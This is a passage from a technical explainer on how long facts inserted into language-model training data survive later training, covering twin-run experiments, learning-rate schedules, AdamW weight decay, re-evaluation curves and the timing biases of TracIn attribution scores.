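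Detecting a surviving fraction of 20 percent by adding seeds alone would take roughly ten times as many runs, at 9.8 hours each. Speck and Shepard suggest using more passages instead, because one more pair of passages takes as much compute as one more seed and also shows whether the result holds for other texts. They list larger or repeated insertions as another option. Their experiment used a single insertion step, so it cannot show how survival changes with timing.

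Comparing each inserted run with its twin would have been misleading. At the end of training, the largest difference came from a run scored on a passage that it had never read. This difference of 0.0522 nats appeared in all eight seeds and exceeded the real effect of either passage at its peak. Speck and Shepard attribute it to drift that the inserted runs share. The same problem arose with the unseen arXiv papers in OLMo 2, and both studies found it by testing on text that the model had not read.

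The distance between the weights of the two runs is no better as a measure of survival. Between a run with the passage inserted and its twin, it was 1.38 at update 249, 219.7 at update 5,049 and 236.9 at the end, which is 44 percent of the distance between two runs with different seeds. It grew more than a hundredfold while the advantage on the passage was shrinking. The distances for fluent prose and random characters were within 2 percent of each other. Under the linear formula for the effect of one update, later training mostly closes the gap between the runs. In a real network, small differences can instead grow, and most of the growth here was unrelated to the passage.

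### Insertions confined to part of a run

The OLMo 2 run spread its insertions over the whole stage, whereas Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each time window. They trained six of the Hubble models, each with about one billion weights, from scratch on 100 billion tokens in 48,000 updates. One model received the inserted texts only in the first half of training, one only in the second half, and four in a single quarter. Most of the sets of book passages, biographies and test questions included texts that appeared 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, plus texts that the researchers left out for comparison.

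The model that received all the insertions in the first quarter of training had not memorized the texts by the end. Checkpoints from the run show that the model can learn inserted texts and then lose them once it stops seeing copies. The model that received all the insertions in the last quarter memorized more than the ordinary Hubble model, whose insertions were spread over all of training, and more of the text could be recovered from it.

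The late texts were better memorized, although the learning rate alone would have favored the early ones. The schedule warms up to 0.0004 over the first 5 percent of the run and then follows a cosine curve down to 0.00004, so the average rate in the last quarter was about a sixth of the average in the first. Forgetting of the early texts therefore outweighed the smaller updates late in the run. In OLMo 2 the two effects roughly balanced.

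Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The Hubble learning rate never falls below a tenth of its peak, so even the last batches change the model noticeably, whereas the OLMo 2 rate goes to zero. The Hubble models also began with random weights and had much more to learn after the first quarter. The measurements differed too. Wei and colleagues tested whether a model gives an inserted text a lower loss, picks the right answer from several options or completes a biography correctly, and they describe the results as lower bounds on what the model has memorized. Banaei and colleagues could detect a trace of 0.02 nats per token by averaging over thousands of pairs, but a trace that small would rarely change which answer a model picks. The first-quarter texts in Hubble may therefore have left a similar faint trace.

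Confining the insertions to a window also increases their density. If 64 copies of a biography are inserted in a quarter of the run, the average gap between them is a quarter as long, so the effect of each copy has less time to fade before the next one arrives. Part of the last-quarter model's advantage over the ordinary model could come from this higher density rather than from recency. Comparing the first and last quarters is cleaner because the copies are equally dense in both.

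Wei and colleagues conclude that developers can reduce the risk of memorization by placing sensitive data early in training. Their results support this for a schedule like theirs and for repeated texts. The OLMo 2 results suggest that early placement would help little for a document that appears once in a stage whose learning rate falls to zero. At the end of that stage, a document from the first few thousand updates had left at least as strong a trace as a document from the last few thousand.

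### Estimating survival without a second run

All of these experiments required new training runs. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how to estimate the same quantities from the saved checkpoints of an existing model. The paper defines memorization as a text's influence on the model's prediction of that same text. Without a twin run for comparison, it uses texts the model never trained on to estimate how well the model would have predicted a text had it not trained on it.

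The method applies difference-in-differences over time. For a group of sequences that the model read at about the same point in training, the tester records the average log-likelihood just before that point and again at a later checkpoint. Log-likelihood is the loss with its sign reversed, so a higher value is better. The tester does the same for a set of validation sequences that the model never reads. The estimated effect is

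(later value for the group − earlier value for the group) − (later value for validation − earlier value for validation).

Suppose the group goes from −3.00 to −2.70 and the validation set from −3.10 to −2.90. The group improved by 0.30 and the validation set by 0.20, so training on the group accounts for 0.10. Comparing only the later values would give 0.20, which overstates the effect because the group was already easier to predict at the start.

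The estimate depends mainly on an assumption that econometricians call parallel trends, which here means that the model would have improved as much on the group as on the validation set if it had not trained on the group. This is plausible when developers shuffle the corpus at random, as they did for the models in this study. It would be doubtful for a run whose data mixture changes over time, since the model might improve at different speeds on a group of mathematics papers and a validation set of web pages regardless of what it trained on. The method can estimate the average effect for the sequences from one stretch of training, but not the effect for one particular document.

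Lesci and colleagues applied it to Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and public checkpoints and training data. They used the versions trained on a deduplicated corpus. Checkpoints were available every 1,000 updates, so they grouped the sequences the model trained on between consecutive checkpoints and sampled 100 from each group. They analysed the first 95,000 of the 143,000 updates, because those 95,000 make up one pass through the corpus. The results form a grid with a row for each group and a column for each checkpoint, which they call the model's memorization profile.

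The diagonal entries of the grid show the immediate effect, measured at the next saved checkpoint. This effect was larger early in training than late, and it followed the cosine-shaped learning-rate schedule. Entries further along a row show how the effect faded. Averaged over the groups, it stopped falling after about 25,000 updates, and it was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models. The smallest model showed no measurable lasting effect. The profile of a model with 410 million weights predicted that of the largest model well, which suggests that developers could run timing tests at small scale first.

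The last column shows the effect remaining at the end of the first pass. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero for many groups and largest for the final groups. This is a recency effect in the model itself, measured without any attribution score. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning-rate schedule is responsible, because the model learns less from each group as the rate falls but also forgets less.

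That explanation alone does not determine which groups should end up with the largest effect, because the two tendencies have opposite effects. The choice of final checkpoint probably helps explain the result. After 95,000 of 143,000 updates, the learning rate on a cosine schedule is still about a quarter of its peak or higher, so the last groups could have a considerable immediate effect with almost no training after them. The last documents in OLMo 2 also had little training after them, but their learning rate was close to zero. A measurement taken partway through a schedule will therefore tend to find a stronger recency effect than one taken at the end. With only 100 sequences per group, an early group could also have kept a small effect that did not reach statistical significance, as in the GPT-2 runs.

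### Why the Pythia results disagree about order

The developers of Pythia had studied the same models and, according to Lesci and colleagues, found that a sequence's position in training did not affect whether the model memorized it. Lesci and colleagues think the results differ because the two groups used different measures of memorization and different statistical methods.

The choice of measure could matter. Lesci and colleagues average the log-likelihood, which reflects small changes in the probability of every token. Another common measure counts a text as memorized only if the model, given the beginning, reproduces the continuation exactly. They point out that using this measure means assuming that the model could not have produced the continuation without training on the text. The assumption is reasonable for a long and unusual passage but not for a short or formulaic one, such as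 a standard licence notice. Short or formulaic texts count as memorized wherever they appear in training, so they add equally to the counts for early and late positions and can hide a difference between them. But a model will seldom reproduce an ordinary text exactly after training on it once, whether early or late in the run.

The statistical method could have a similar effect. In the memorization profiles, the recency effect is concentrated in the last groups before the end of the first pass, and for many earlier groups it is indistinguishable from zero. A test for a steady trend across all of training, or a comparison of large blocks of it, could easily miss a rise confined to the end. Lesci and colleagues compared each group with its own earlier performance and with unseen text, which removes much of the variation in difficulty that would otherwise hide a small effect.

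The OLMo 2 results suggest that both groups may have been right about what they measured. An analysis of a finished model could find no effect of position because high immediate effects and heavy forgetting had cancelled out, while checkpoints from the middle of the same run would show large differences between early and late texts. In the Hubble models, repeated texts were easier to recover after late insertion, which makes it less likely that order never matters under a measure based on exact reproduction. The disagreement is still open for texts that appear only once. Applying both measures to the same Pythia sequences, at the end of the first pass and again at the final checkpoint, would separate the effect of the measure from that of the checkpoint.

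## Calculating from the schedule how much later training will overwrite

Before training starts, a tester can estimate how much of an injected fact will remain at the end, because the schedule gives the learning rate at the insertion step and at every later step. The schedule does not show how fast a particular model forgets, so the tester has to get that from a pilot run or published measurements.

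### Remaining learning rate

The remaining learning rate after an insertion is the sum of the learning rates of all later updates, so 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.0001 give 0.1. This sum measures later training better than the number of updates does, because Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Each update therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient was, and a thousand updates at a tenth of the peak rate can move the weights about as far as a hundred at the peak.

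At a constant rate, the remaining learning rate is the rate times the number of updates left. Under linear decay, it is the number of updates left times the average of the current rate and the final rate. For a cosine decay that lasts D updates and falls from a rate of max to a rate of min, let p be the fraction of the decay completed at the insertion step. Then

remaining learning rate ≈ D × [min × (1 − p) + ½ (max − min) × (1 − p − sin(πp)/π)].

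For any other schedule, a short script can add up the rates, working backwards from the last update.

Speck and Shepard's schedule peaks at 0.0006 at update 200 and follows a cosine curve down to 0.00006 at update 9,536, so the decay lasts D = 9,336 updates. At the midpoint of the decay, the formula gives 9,336 × [0.00006 × 0.5 + 0.00027 × (0.5 − 0.318)], or about 0.74. The table compares this schedule with two others that have the same peak and length.

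| Insertion step | Updates left | Constant at 0.0006 | Linear decay to 0.00006 | Cosine decay to 0.00006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (peak) | 9,336 | 5.60 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| 4,868 (midpoint of the decay) | 4,668 | 2.80 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 8,602 (90% of the decay) | 934 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Under the cosine schedule, half of the updates come after a fact inserted at the midpoint, but they account for only 24 percent of the learning rate summed over all updates. For a fact inserted 90 percent of the way through the decay, the remaining tenth of the updates accounts for only 2 percent. The learning rate has fallen to 0.000073 by then, about 12 percent of its peak, so the model also learns much less from the fact.

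### Retention in a retrieval model

The most direct test of remaining learning rate as a measure of later overwriting is in *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned a language model with four billion weights to act as an index of 201 million web pages, so that it answers a search query with a two-token code identifying one page. Each training example pairs a query with a page that users clicked. Xu and colleagues call the remaining learning rate the "cumulative learning rate" and calculate it for each example by summing the learning rates from the update after it to the last update of the run. They shuffled the examples, so an example's position in training was unrelated to its difficulty.

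In one training round, the right page stayed among the model's ten best answers if the learning rates of all updates after the last exposure summed to less than about 0.29. Half of the pairs had dropped out of the top ten by 0.42, and the model had forgotten the pairs above about 0.56. In a later round, the model retained pairs seen early in the decay as well as pairs seen later, even though about 5,900 updates followed the early ones. The learning rates of those updates summed to only about 0.30. At the peak rate of 0.0001, they would have summed to 0.59, enough to erase the pairs.

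The remaining learning rate does not measure how much the model initially learned. Xu and colleagues ran two versions of the last round with the same examples in the same order. The first lowered the rate steadily from its peak, and the second held it at 35 percent of the peak until near the end. Pairs seen once early in the decay had almost the same remaining learning rate in both versions, 0.45 and 0.44, but the model trained on them at 79 percent of the peak rate in the first version and 35 percent in the second. Compared with before the round, the share of queries for which the model ranked the right page first rose by 6.2 points in the first version and 0.3 points in the second.

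That gap is much larger than the ratio of the learning rates, probably because an example has to gain a certain amount before its page overtakes the other candidates. The version with the steadily falling rate lost its advantage later, when its rate fell below a fifth of the peak and it learned almost nothing from new examples. Over the whole decay, the two versions retained almost the same share of pairs seen once, 77.4 and 77.3 percent.

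Xu and colleagues found that retention of a pair depended on the training that followed it, not on how many other pairs the model had to hold. To test whether models lose examples because they run out of room, they trained models on 8 million pages and on 32 million. The larger set reduced what the models learned per pair about the first token of the code by up to 0.67 nats. When they compared only pairs followed by similar amounts of training, the reduction disappeared, and the larger set came out slightly ahead, by 0.12 nats on average.

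The thresholds of 0.29, 0.42 and 0.56 should not be applied to an invented fact in ordinary text, because they come from a task in which the model had to pick one page out of 201 million, and a page counted as retained if it was among the model's first ten answers. In smaller runs, Xu and colleagues required the page to be the first answer, and a remaining learning rate of only 0.04 to 0.12 was enough for models with four and eight billion weights to lose half of what a pair had added.

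### From the schedule to a predicted effect

A tester can turn the one-direction formula into a forecast by replacing the curvature with a measured forgetting constant k, which combines everything that overwrites the fact:

final effect ∝ learning rate at insertion × exp(−k × remaining learning rate).

A pilot run with a few insertions gives the remaining learning rate and the surviving fraction for each one, and k = −ln(surviving fraction) / (remaining learning rate).

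In the OLMo 2 measurements, for example, the documents inserted before update 4,000 kept 21 percent of their effect. Their remaining learning rate at the first measurement averaged about 0.71 on that run's schedule, so k is about 2.2. The next table applies this value to the cosine schedule. Its last column is in units of the immediate effect a fact would have at the peak rate.

| Insertion step | Rate, share of peak | Remaining learning rate | Predicted surviving fraction | Predicted final effect |
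|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 3.08 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 2,534 | 87% | 1.74 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 4,868 | 55% | 0.74 | 20% | 0.11 |
| 7,202 | 23% | 0.20 | 64% | 0.15 |
| 8,602 | 12% | 0.06 | 88% | 0.11 |
| 9,536 | 10% | 0 | 100% | 0.10 |

A fact has the largest predicted effect when it is inserted about two thirds of the way through the decay. A fact in the last batch has about the same predicted effect as one at the midpoint, because the model learns less from it but forgets none of it. A test that inserted facts only at these two points would find no effect of timing.

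These numbers are illustrative, because k differs between models. The predicted surviving fraction for update 200 is 0.1 percent. Speck and Shepard estimated about 24 percent for the Harrington passage, which was inserted at that update, but their estimate was too uncertain to support or contradict the prediction.

A single value of k is also too simple within one run. The documents that OLMo 2 read after update 20,000 had an average remaining learning rate of less than 0.01 when researchers first measured their effect, but they still lost 18 percent of it. That implies a k of about 20 or more, roughly ten times the value for the early documents. Forgetting is fast at the beginning and slow later because effects along steep directions of the loss disappear first. If k were 22 throughout, the fact in the last batch would have by far the largest effect. A pilot run therefore needs insertions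 both long before the end and shortly before it, and a tester should interpolate between the measured surviving fractions instead of fitting one exponential to the whole run.

### What AdamW's weight decay and momentum add

AdamW has a forgetting mechanism that does not depend on the training text. At every update, it shrinks all the weights slightly, by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant called the weight decay. Everything that earlier updates contributed shrinks with them. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, build on the observation that the final weights are therefore a weighted average of all past updates. With a learning rate of ηᵢ at update i, a weight decay of λ and T updates in total, the weight of update i in this average is

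cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − η_Tλ).

If the learning rate times the weight decay were always 0.1, the last update would have a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09 and the one before that 0.081. In real training the product is much smaller, so the average spans thousands of updates.

When each factor is close to 1, the product is approximately exp(−λ × remaining learning rate), which is the same rule as before with the weight decay λ in place of k. On the cosine schedule with a weight decay of 0.1, an update at step 200 keeps 73 percent of its contribution, one at the midpoint keeps 93 percent, and one made 90 percent of the way through the learning-rate decay keeps 99 percent. Multiplying these by the learning rate at each point gives weights of 0.73, 0.51 and 0.12. Averaging alone would therefore favour early facts over late ones by a factor of six, the reverse of what the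 forgetting constant from OLMo 2 predicts.

The difference arises because later gradients also overwrite a fact, and on this schedule they do so much faster than weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every direction at the same rate, whatever the later text contains, while later gradients overwrite fastest in the directions that matter for the later text and may leave others almost untouched. With plain stochastic gradient descent and weight decay, each later update multiplies the gap between a run and its twin by about 1 − η(h + λ) along a direction with curvature h, so the two rates of forgetting add. Xu and colleagues trained their retrieval model without weight decay and it still forgot, which they attribute to interference from later updates.

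The average also treats the later updates as fixed, but in a twin run they change because each gradient comes from slightly different weights. A large cᵢ therefore shows that the optimizer kept an update, but that update may no longer improve the model's prediction of the fact.

Momentum spreads an example's contribution over several updates. With the common setting of 0.9, a gradient makes 10 percent of its total contribution at its own update and 9 percent at the next, with about half made within seven updates and 99 percent within 44. On a run of 9,536 updates this hardly changes the remaining learning rate, but measuring an example's effect right after the insertion step will underestimate it. Facts in the last few batches never contribute fully. Bergsma and colleagues varied the momentum setting from 0 to 0.999 and found almost the same pattern of retention over training. Only very large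 momentum moved the best-retained point slightly earlier.

### Re-scoring the training data with the finished model

Bergsma and colleagues also measured retention directly. After training a model, they used its final weights to compute the loss on each training batch in order, which gave what they call a training re-evaluation curve. If the batches all come from the same mixture of text, their average difficulty is the same throughout training, so a dip in the curve marks data that the final model retained better. The loss on a batch the model has forgotten is about the same as on text it never read. They computed almost 600 curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights.

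They then tested whether the curve shows at what point in training a block of data helps most. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models with 610 million weights, each on 50 billion tokens. Each model received a block of 5 billion tokens rich in computer code in a different tenth of its training. Under all three schedules, the model that received the block where the re-evaluation curve was lowest did best on unseen code.

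The best place for the code was not always at the end. When one schedule cut the rate to 1 percent of its peak after 70 percent of training, the best place was before the cut. The ordinary training loss fell sharply after the cut, so a developer might mistakenly save the best data for that stretch. When the rate decayed linearly to zero, the curve turned upwards in the last updates, although the last tenth as a whole was still the best of the ten positions. The model learns almost nothing from a batch at a near-zero rate, so it has almost nothing to retain.

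Bergsma and colleagues use this to explain a published result. The developers of Llama 3 trained on school mathematics problems at the end of pretraining and saw strong gains in a model with 8 billion weights but none in one with 405 billion. Training on these problems took only about three updates for the larger model, while its learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. The explanation fits the result, but nobody retrained the model to confirm it.

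To predict the curve before training, they fitted a short formula:

predicted loss = 1 − √c(t) × tᵐ.

Here t is the fraction of training completed, c(t) is the rescaled AdamW weight at that point, and a value of 1 stands for data that the model has forgotten. The exponent m controls how strongly the formula discounts early data. With m = 4, the contribution of a batch halfway through training is divided by 16. The discount accounts for changes in the model, since an update that improved the prediction of a batch early on may no longer do so after the other weights have moved. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, the lost improvement grows with the sum of learning rate times curvature over the rest of training, so it also depends on the remaining learning rate.

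The value of m depends on the number of training tokens per weight and on how far back the AdamW average reaches. Bergsma and colleagues fitted this dependence on their smallest models and applied it to models up to 30 times larger, where the predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The formula fitted on linear decay was less accurate on cosine schedules, with a correlation of 0.94, which rose to 0.98 after the researchers refitted it.

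Another comparison supports estimating overwriting from the remaining learning rates. Two models followed very different schedules for the first 80 percent of training, one with repeated rises and falls, and the same schedule after that. Their re-evaluation curves matched in the final 20 percent after a brief transition, so the earlier schedule had hardly any lasting effect on how well the models retained data from that final part.

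Bergsma and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs in which the AdamW average reaches back over 0.1 to 100 percent of training. Speck and Shepard's schedule with a weight decay of 0.1 falls outside that range, because the average would reach back about 1.7 times the length of the run. The formula also predicts the shape of the curve but not its depth, and depth was a poor guide to performance across schedules. When the researchers continued training a model with 3.9 billion weights at three different peak rates, the highest rate produced the deepest dip and the worst performance on unseen mathematics.

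A re-evaluation curve also shows only what is left at the end of training, so it cannot separate the immediate effect from the surviving fraction. Bergsma and colleagues suggest using these curves to check attribution methods. They point out that the early part of their curves is flat, at the level of forgotten data, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the earliest training data had high influence. The two groups measured different things, since Wang and colleagues calculated influence from gradients and divided out the learning rate, while Bergsma and colleagues measured the loss on the batch itself. A tester who needs to know whether early documents still matter in a particular run can find out with a few twin runs.

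### Changing the learning rate of a whole run

A tester who continues training a finished model has to choose a peak rate for the new stage. Multiplying every rate by a factor f increases both the immediate effect of a new fact and the forgetting. Under the one-direction rule, the fact's final effect is proportional to f × exp(−f × k × remaining learning rate). This final effect is largest when 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the immediate effect survives. At lower rates the model learns too little, and at higher rates it overwrites too much. For a fact learned before the new stage, a higher rate only shrinks the effect under this rule.

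Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, also found that models both learned and forgot more at higher learning rates. They trained six open models further on web text from after each model's original training data, then asked them questions generated from daily news. They counted acquisition as the share of questions a model got wrong before the extra training and right afterwards, and forgetting as the share that went from right to wrong. The net gain was largest at intermediate rates, between about 0.00001 and 0.00005.

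The most detailed sweep tested nine or more peak learning rates on Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-weight model. The original model averaged 0.46 on the news questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score was still 0.46 after training at a rate of 0.000001, rose to 0.51 at 0.00003 and fell to 0.45 at 0.0003. The score clearly drops at both lower and higher rates, but the exact best rate is unclear because every rate from 0.00002 to 0.0001 scored between 0.49 and 0.51. When the researchers repeated runs for two other models, scores changed by up to 0.015. They also caution that they did the detailed sweep on only one model.

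None of the 191 combinations of models, learning rates, datasets and training methods avoided the trade-off, and a model lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one it gained. These are counts of answers without twin runs, so they cannot show which document caused a gain or a loss. They do show that raising the learning rate to make injected facts easier to detect also makes the model forget what it learned before more quickly.

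### Where the prediction fails

The remaining learning rate doesn't account for the content of later text, some of which may repeat or resemble the injected fact. Five of the six models that Öncel and colleagues trained on new data got better at questions about events from before their original training ended, although research on continued training has long warned that new data can erase old knowledge. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to repetition. Only 30 to 40 percent of the web addresses in the new data had never appeared in an earlier crawl, so the models had probably already been trained on many of the pages.

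Later text that restates a fact helps the model recall it but reduces the influence of the first document, because the twin trained without that document also learns the fact from the later text. Calculating from the schedule therefore overestimates forgetting when measuring recall and underestimates it when measuring influence.

Forgetting is also hard to predict for facts inserted during warm-up. On the cosine schedule, the remaining learning rate is only about 0.06 higher after the first update than at the peak, so a prediction based on it would be almost the same for facts inserted at either point. But the model changes very quickly during warm-up, and Wang and colleagues found that its gradients are large and unstable then. Bergsma and colleagues showed that the model's state matters even when the schedule is the same. They trained two models with 3.9 billion weights on the same data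 at the same learning rates, one from random weights and one from a pretrained checkpoint, and the models' re-evaluation curves had different shapes. A forgetting constant measured in fine-tuning may therefore be wrong for the start of pretraining.

A later stage with its own warm-up also adds to the remaining learning rate of every earlier fact. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 updates at 0.0001 adds 0.1, more than the 0.06 that the cosine schedule leaves after 90 percent of its decay. Some examples in the retrieval model had a much larger remaining learning rate, about 8.6, because Xu and colleagues trained it for four more rounds. Each round raised the learning rate back to its peak, and the model's accuracy fell by 4.6 points at the start of one round and 3.6 at the start of another before it recovered.

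Changing the batch size changes the number of updates and each example's share of an update. Xu and colleagues retrained a model with 600 million weights at half to four times the original batch size, scaling the learning rate in proportion. At every batch size, the model retained 67 to 72 percent as much from pairs seen when the remaining learning rate was about 0.2 as from pairs seen when it was about 0.035. The sum of the learning rate over the remaining updates therefore predicted forgetting regardless of batch size.

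Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate did change the immediate effect. In a model with 4 billion weights, it raised the share of trained pairs that the model ranked first from 37.9 to 43.5 percent. A likely reason is that Adam divides the averaged gradient by its typical size. A larger batch averages out more noise, which shrinks that size, so each example's share of the update falls by a smaller factor than the batch grows. A tester who moves a pilot run to a different batch size can reuse the forgetting constant but has to measure the immediate effect again.

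The forgetting pattern can change at very large batch sizes. Bergsma and colleagues found similar re-evaluation curves for batch sizes from 63 to 2,016 when they adjusted the weight decay to keep the AdamW average the same length. At a batch size of 8,064, well past the point where larger batches stop using the data efficiently, the curve had a clearly different shape.

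## Checking whether TracIn and similar scores favour late examples

With a schedule and a pilot run, a tester can estimate how much early and late facts should influence the finished model, but an attribution score may rank them differently. TracIn's idealized form is expected to overstate the influence of early examples, while its practical form, TracInCP, can overstate that of late ones. No published experiment seems to have plotted TracIn scores against insertion step alongside the influence measured by twin runs, so the calculations below show only what the formulas imply.

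### Three scores built from gradient products

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a model that trains on one example at a time. Each time it trains on an example z, its loss on a test question z′ changes a little. Idealized TracIn adds up these changes:

TracInIdeal(z, z′) = Σ [ℓ(wₜ, z′) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′)], summed over the updates t that used z.

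In this formula, wₜ is the weights before update t and ℓ is the loss. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents of the model's answer and examples with negative scores opponents.

The scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the loss on the question. If later batches erase what a fact contributed, the fact keeps its full score and the later examples get negative scores.

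To compute this sum, a developer would have to know the question during training, and there is no obvious way to divide the change in loss among the examples in a batch. Pruthi and colleagues therefore estimate each change from the gradients:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′), summed over the same updates.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and ηₜ is again the learning rate. In a small handwritten-digit classifier, these estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the measured changes in loss at each update.

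This version still needs the weights at every update, and developers save only a few checkpoints. TracInCP, the practical version, replaces the updates with k checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′), summed over checkpoints i = 1 to k.

The sum no longer depends on when the model trained on z. Pruthi and colleagues justify this by assuming that the model visits every example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, at a constant learning rate, and by approximating the weights at each visit by the first checkpoint after it. The assumption suits a model that makes many passes over its data. Their image classifier made 270 passes, and they took checkpoints only at the end of a pass.

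The assumption fails for a language model that reads its corpus once, because at most one of the k terms for each document can correspond to a real visit. *Simfluence* (2023) describes each term as the loss reduction that would have followed from a training step on the example at that checkpoint, when the model was probably training on something else. Pruthi and colleagues accept this reading and point out that it lets a tester score text the model never trained on.

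A final-checkpoint score keeps only the last term:

final-checkpoint score = ∇ℓ(w, z) · ∇ℓ(w, z′), with w the weights of the finished model.

According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), researchers often use only the last checkpoint because using several takes much more compute. Influence functions also include the inverse Hessian in the gradient dot product that TracIn uses.

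Hammoudeh and Lowd note that TracInCP gives two identical training examples the same score, whereas idealized TracIn almost certainly gives them different ones. Pruthi and colleagues regard the identical scores as an improvement in one sense, since another run would visit the data in a different order, but a timing test concerns the order used in one particular run. Timing can still affect TracInCP scores indirectly, because the gradients for a fact are smaller at checkpoints where the model has already learned it. Two different facts inserted at different steps can therefore receive different scores.

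### Idealized TracIn and later overwriting

TracIn leaves out the effect of later training, which is one factor in the formula for trajectory-specific influence, and it uses the question's gradient at insertion instead of at the end of training. In the one-direction model, its score is therefore proportional to the learning rate at insertion.

With linear decay, a fact injected with 90 percent of training left would get a TracIn score of 0.9, and one injected with 10 percent left would get 0.1, a ratio of nine. The true influences in that model were 0.178 and 0.098, a ratio of less than two. At a constant learning rate, the two TracIn scores would be equal, although the late fact had about 25 times as much influence. Under both schedules, TracIn overstates the early fact's influence relative to the late one's. The same holds whenever later training shrinks the effect of an update, because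 early updates have more training after them.

The documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted into OLMo 2 show roughly how large this error is in a real run. A perfectly computed idealized TracIn score would have followed the immediate effect, so it would have scored the early documents about four times as high as the late ones, although both had almost the same effect at the end of the run.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) describes a way to compute the gradient products during training, without saved checkpoints. Its simplest score has the same form as idealized TracIn. This removes the error from using only a few checkpoints, but the score still leaves out later overwriting and should favour early examples in the same way.

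### One fact and five checkpoints

TracInCP can have the opposite bias. Suppose a run has five checkpoints, with learning rates of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The document and the test question contain the same text, so the dot product of their gradients is the squared length of one gradient. Let this be 1 before the model learns the fact and 0.1 afterwards. The table shows what each checkpoint adds to the score.

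| Model trains on the fact | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 | TracInCP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between checkpoints 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| Between checkpoints 4 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.82 |
| Never | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.00 |

The late fact scores more than twice as high as the early one. Nearly all of its score comes from the four checkpoints before its insertion. The model had not yet learned the fact at those checkpoints, so its gradient was large, and this gradient is added to the sum as influence.

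If the tester counts only the checkpoint just before each exposure, the early fact scores 1.0 and the late fact 0.4. These scores are much closer to those of idealized TracIn, which on this schedule would be about 0.9 and 0.3, matching the learning rates halfway between the checkpoints. Under Pruthi and colleagues' rule, the tester uses the first checkpoint after the exposure. By then the model has learned the fact, and the scores fall to 0.08 and 0.02.

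None of these pairs of scores gives the true influence, which depends on how much of each fact survives. If the facts survived at the rates measured in OLMo 2, 21 percent for early documents and 82 percent for late ones, the idealized scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would shrink to about 0.19 and 0.25. The late fact would then have about 1.3 times the influence of the early one. TracInCP would score the late fact 2.4 times as high as the early one, and idealized TracIn would score the early fact three times as high as the late one.

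The last row of the table is more worrying than the gap between the early and late scores. A fact that the model never trained on gets the highest score, because its gradient never shrinks. If a tester includes a text containing such a fact among the candidates, it should outrank both injected documents.

How much TracInCP favours the late fact depends on how thoroughly the model learns the fact. The squared gradient could plausibly drop from 1 to 0.1 after many repetitions or intensive fine-tuning, but not after a single exposure in pretraining, which typically improves the prediction by a few hundredths of a nat per token. If the squared gradient fell only to 0.98, the early fact would score 2.96 and the late one about 3.00, so TracInCP would show almost no recency bias. On the OLMo 2 documents, its scores might look correct because the true influence was also nearly flat, but it would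 give the held-out documents about the same score as the inserted ones.

### Checkpoint choice, forgetting and normalization

Common variations in computing these scores can enlarge, remove or reverse the late advantage in the example. In the rows with forgetting, the early fact's squared gradient rises again after its insertion, from 0.1 at checkpoint 2 to 0.4, 0.7 and finally 0.9.

| Version of the score | Fact seen between checkpoints 1 and 2 | Fact seen between checkpoints 4 and 5 |
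|---|---|---|
| All five checkpoints | 1.20 | 2.82 |
| All five, without the learning rates | 1.40 | 4.10 |
| Checkpoints 4 and 5 only | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Checkpoint 5 only | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All five, early fact forgotten | 1.78 | 2.82 |
| Checkpoint 5 only, early fact forgotten | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| All five, cosine similarity | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Leaving out the learning rates widens the gap, because the late checkpoints then count as much as the early ones, and only the late fact is still unlearned at those checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues found that equal weights gave similar results on their image classifier and suggested ignoring the learning rate to simplify the code. Their test was to find mislabelled images, which the model saw in every pass, so the test could not have revealed a timing problem.

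Forgetting lowers the early fact's true influence but raises its score, because the fact's gradient grows back towards its original size as the model forgets it. With all five checkpoints, this narrows the gap between the early and late facts' scores but cannot reverse it unless the gradient grows beyond its original size. With the last checkpoint alone, the forgotten early fact scores nine times as high as the late fact, which the model still remembers. A final-checkpoint score can therefore favour early examples because the model has forgotten them.

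Pruthi and colleagues advise choosing checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily and avoiding the unstable start of training and the flat end, where gradients are tiny. In their digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed with full TracIn better than scores from the last checkpoint did. But agreement with full TracIn does not show that a score measures influence on the finished model. A language model's loss usually falls fastest early in training, so following the advice would put most checkpoints there. Any fact inserted after the last chosen checkpoint would then get exactly the same score as if the model had never trained on it.

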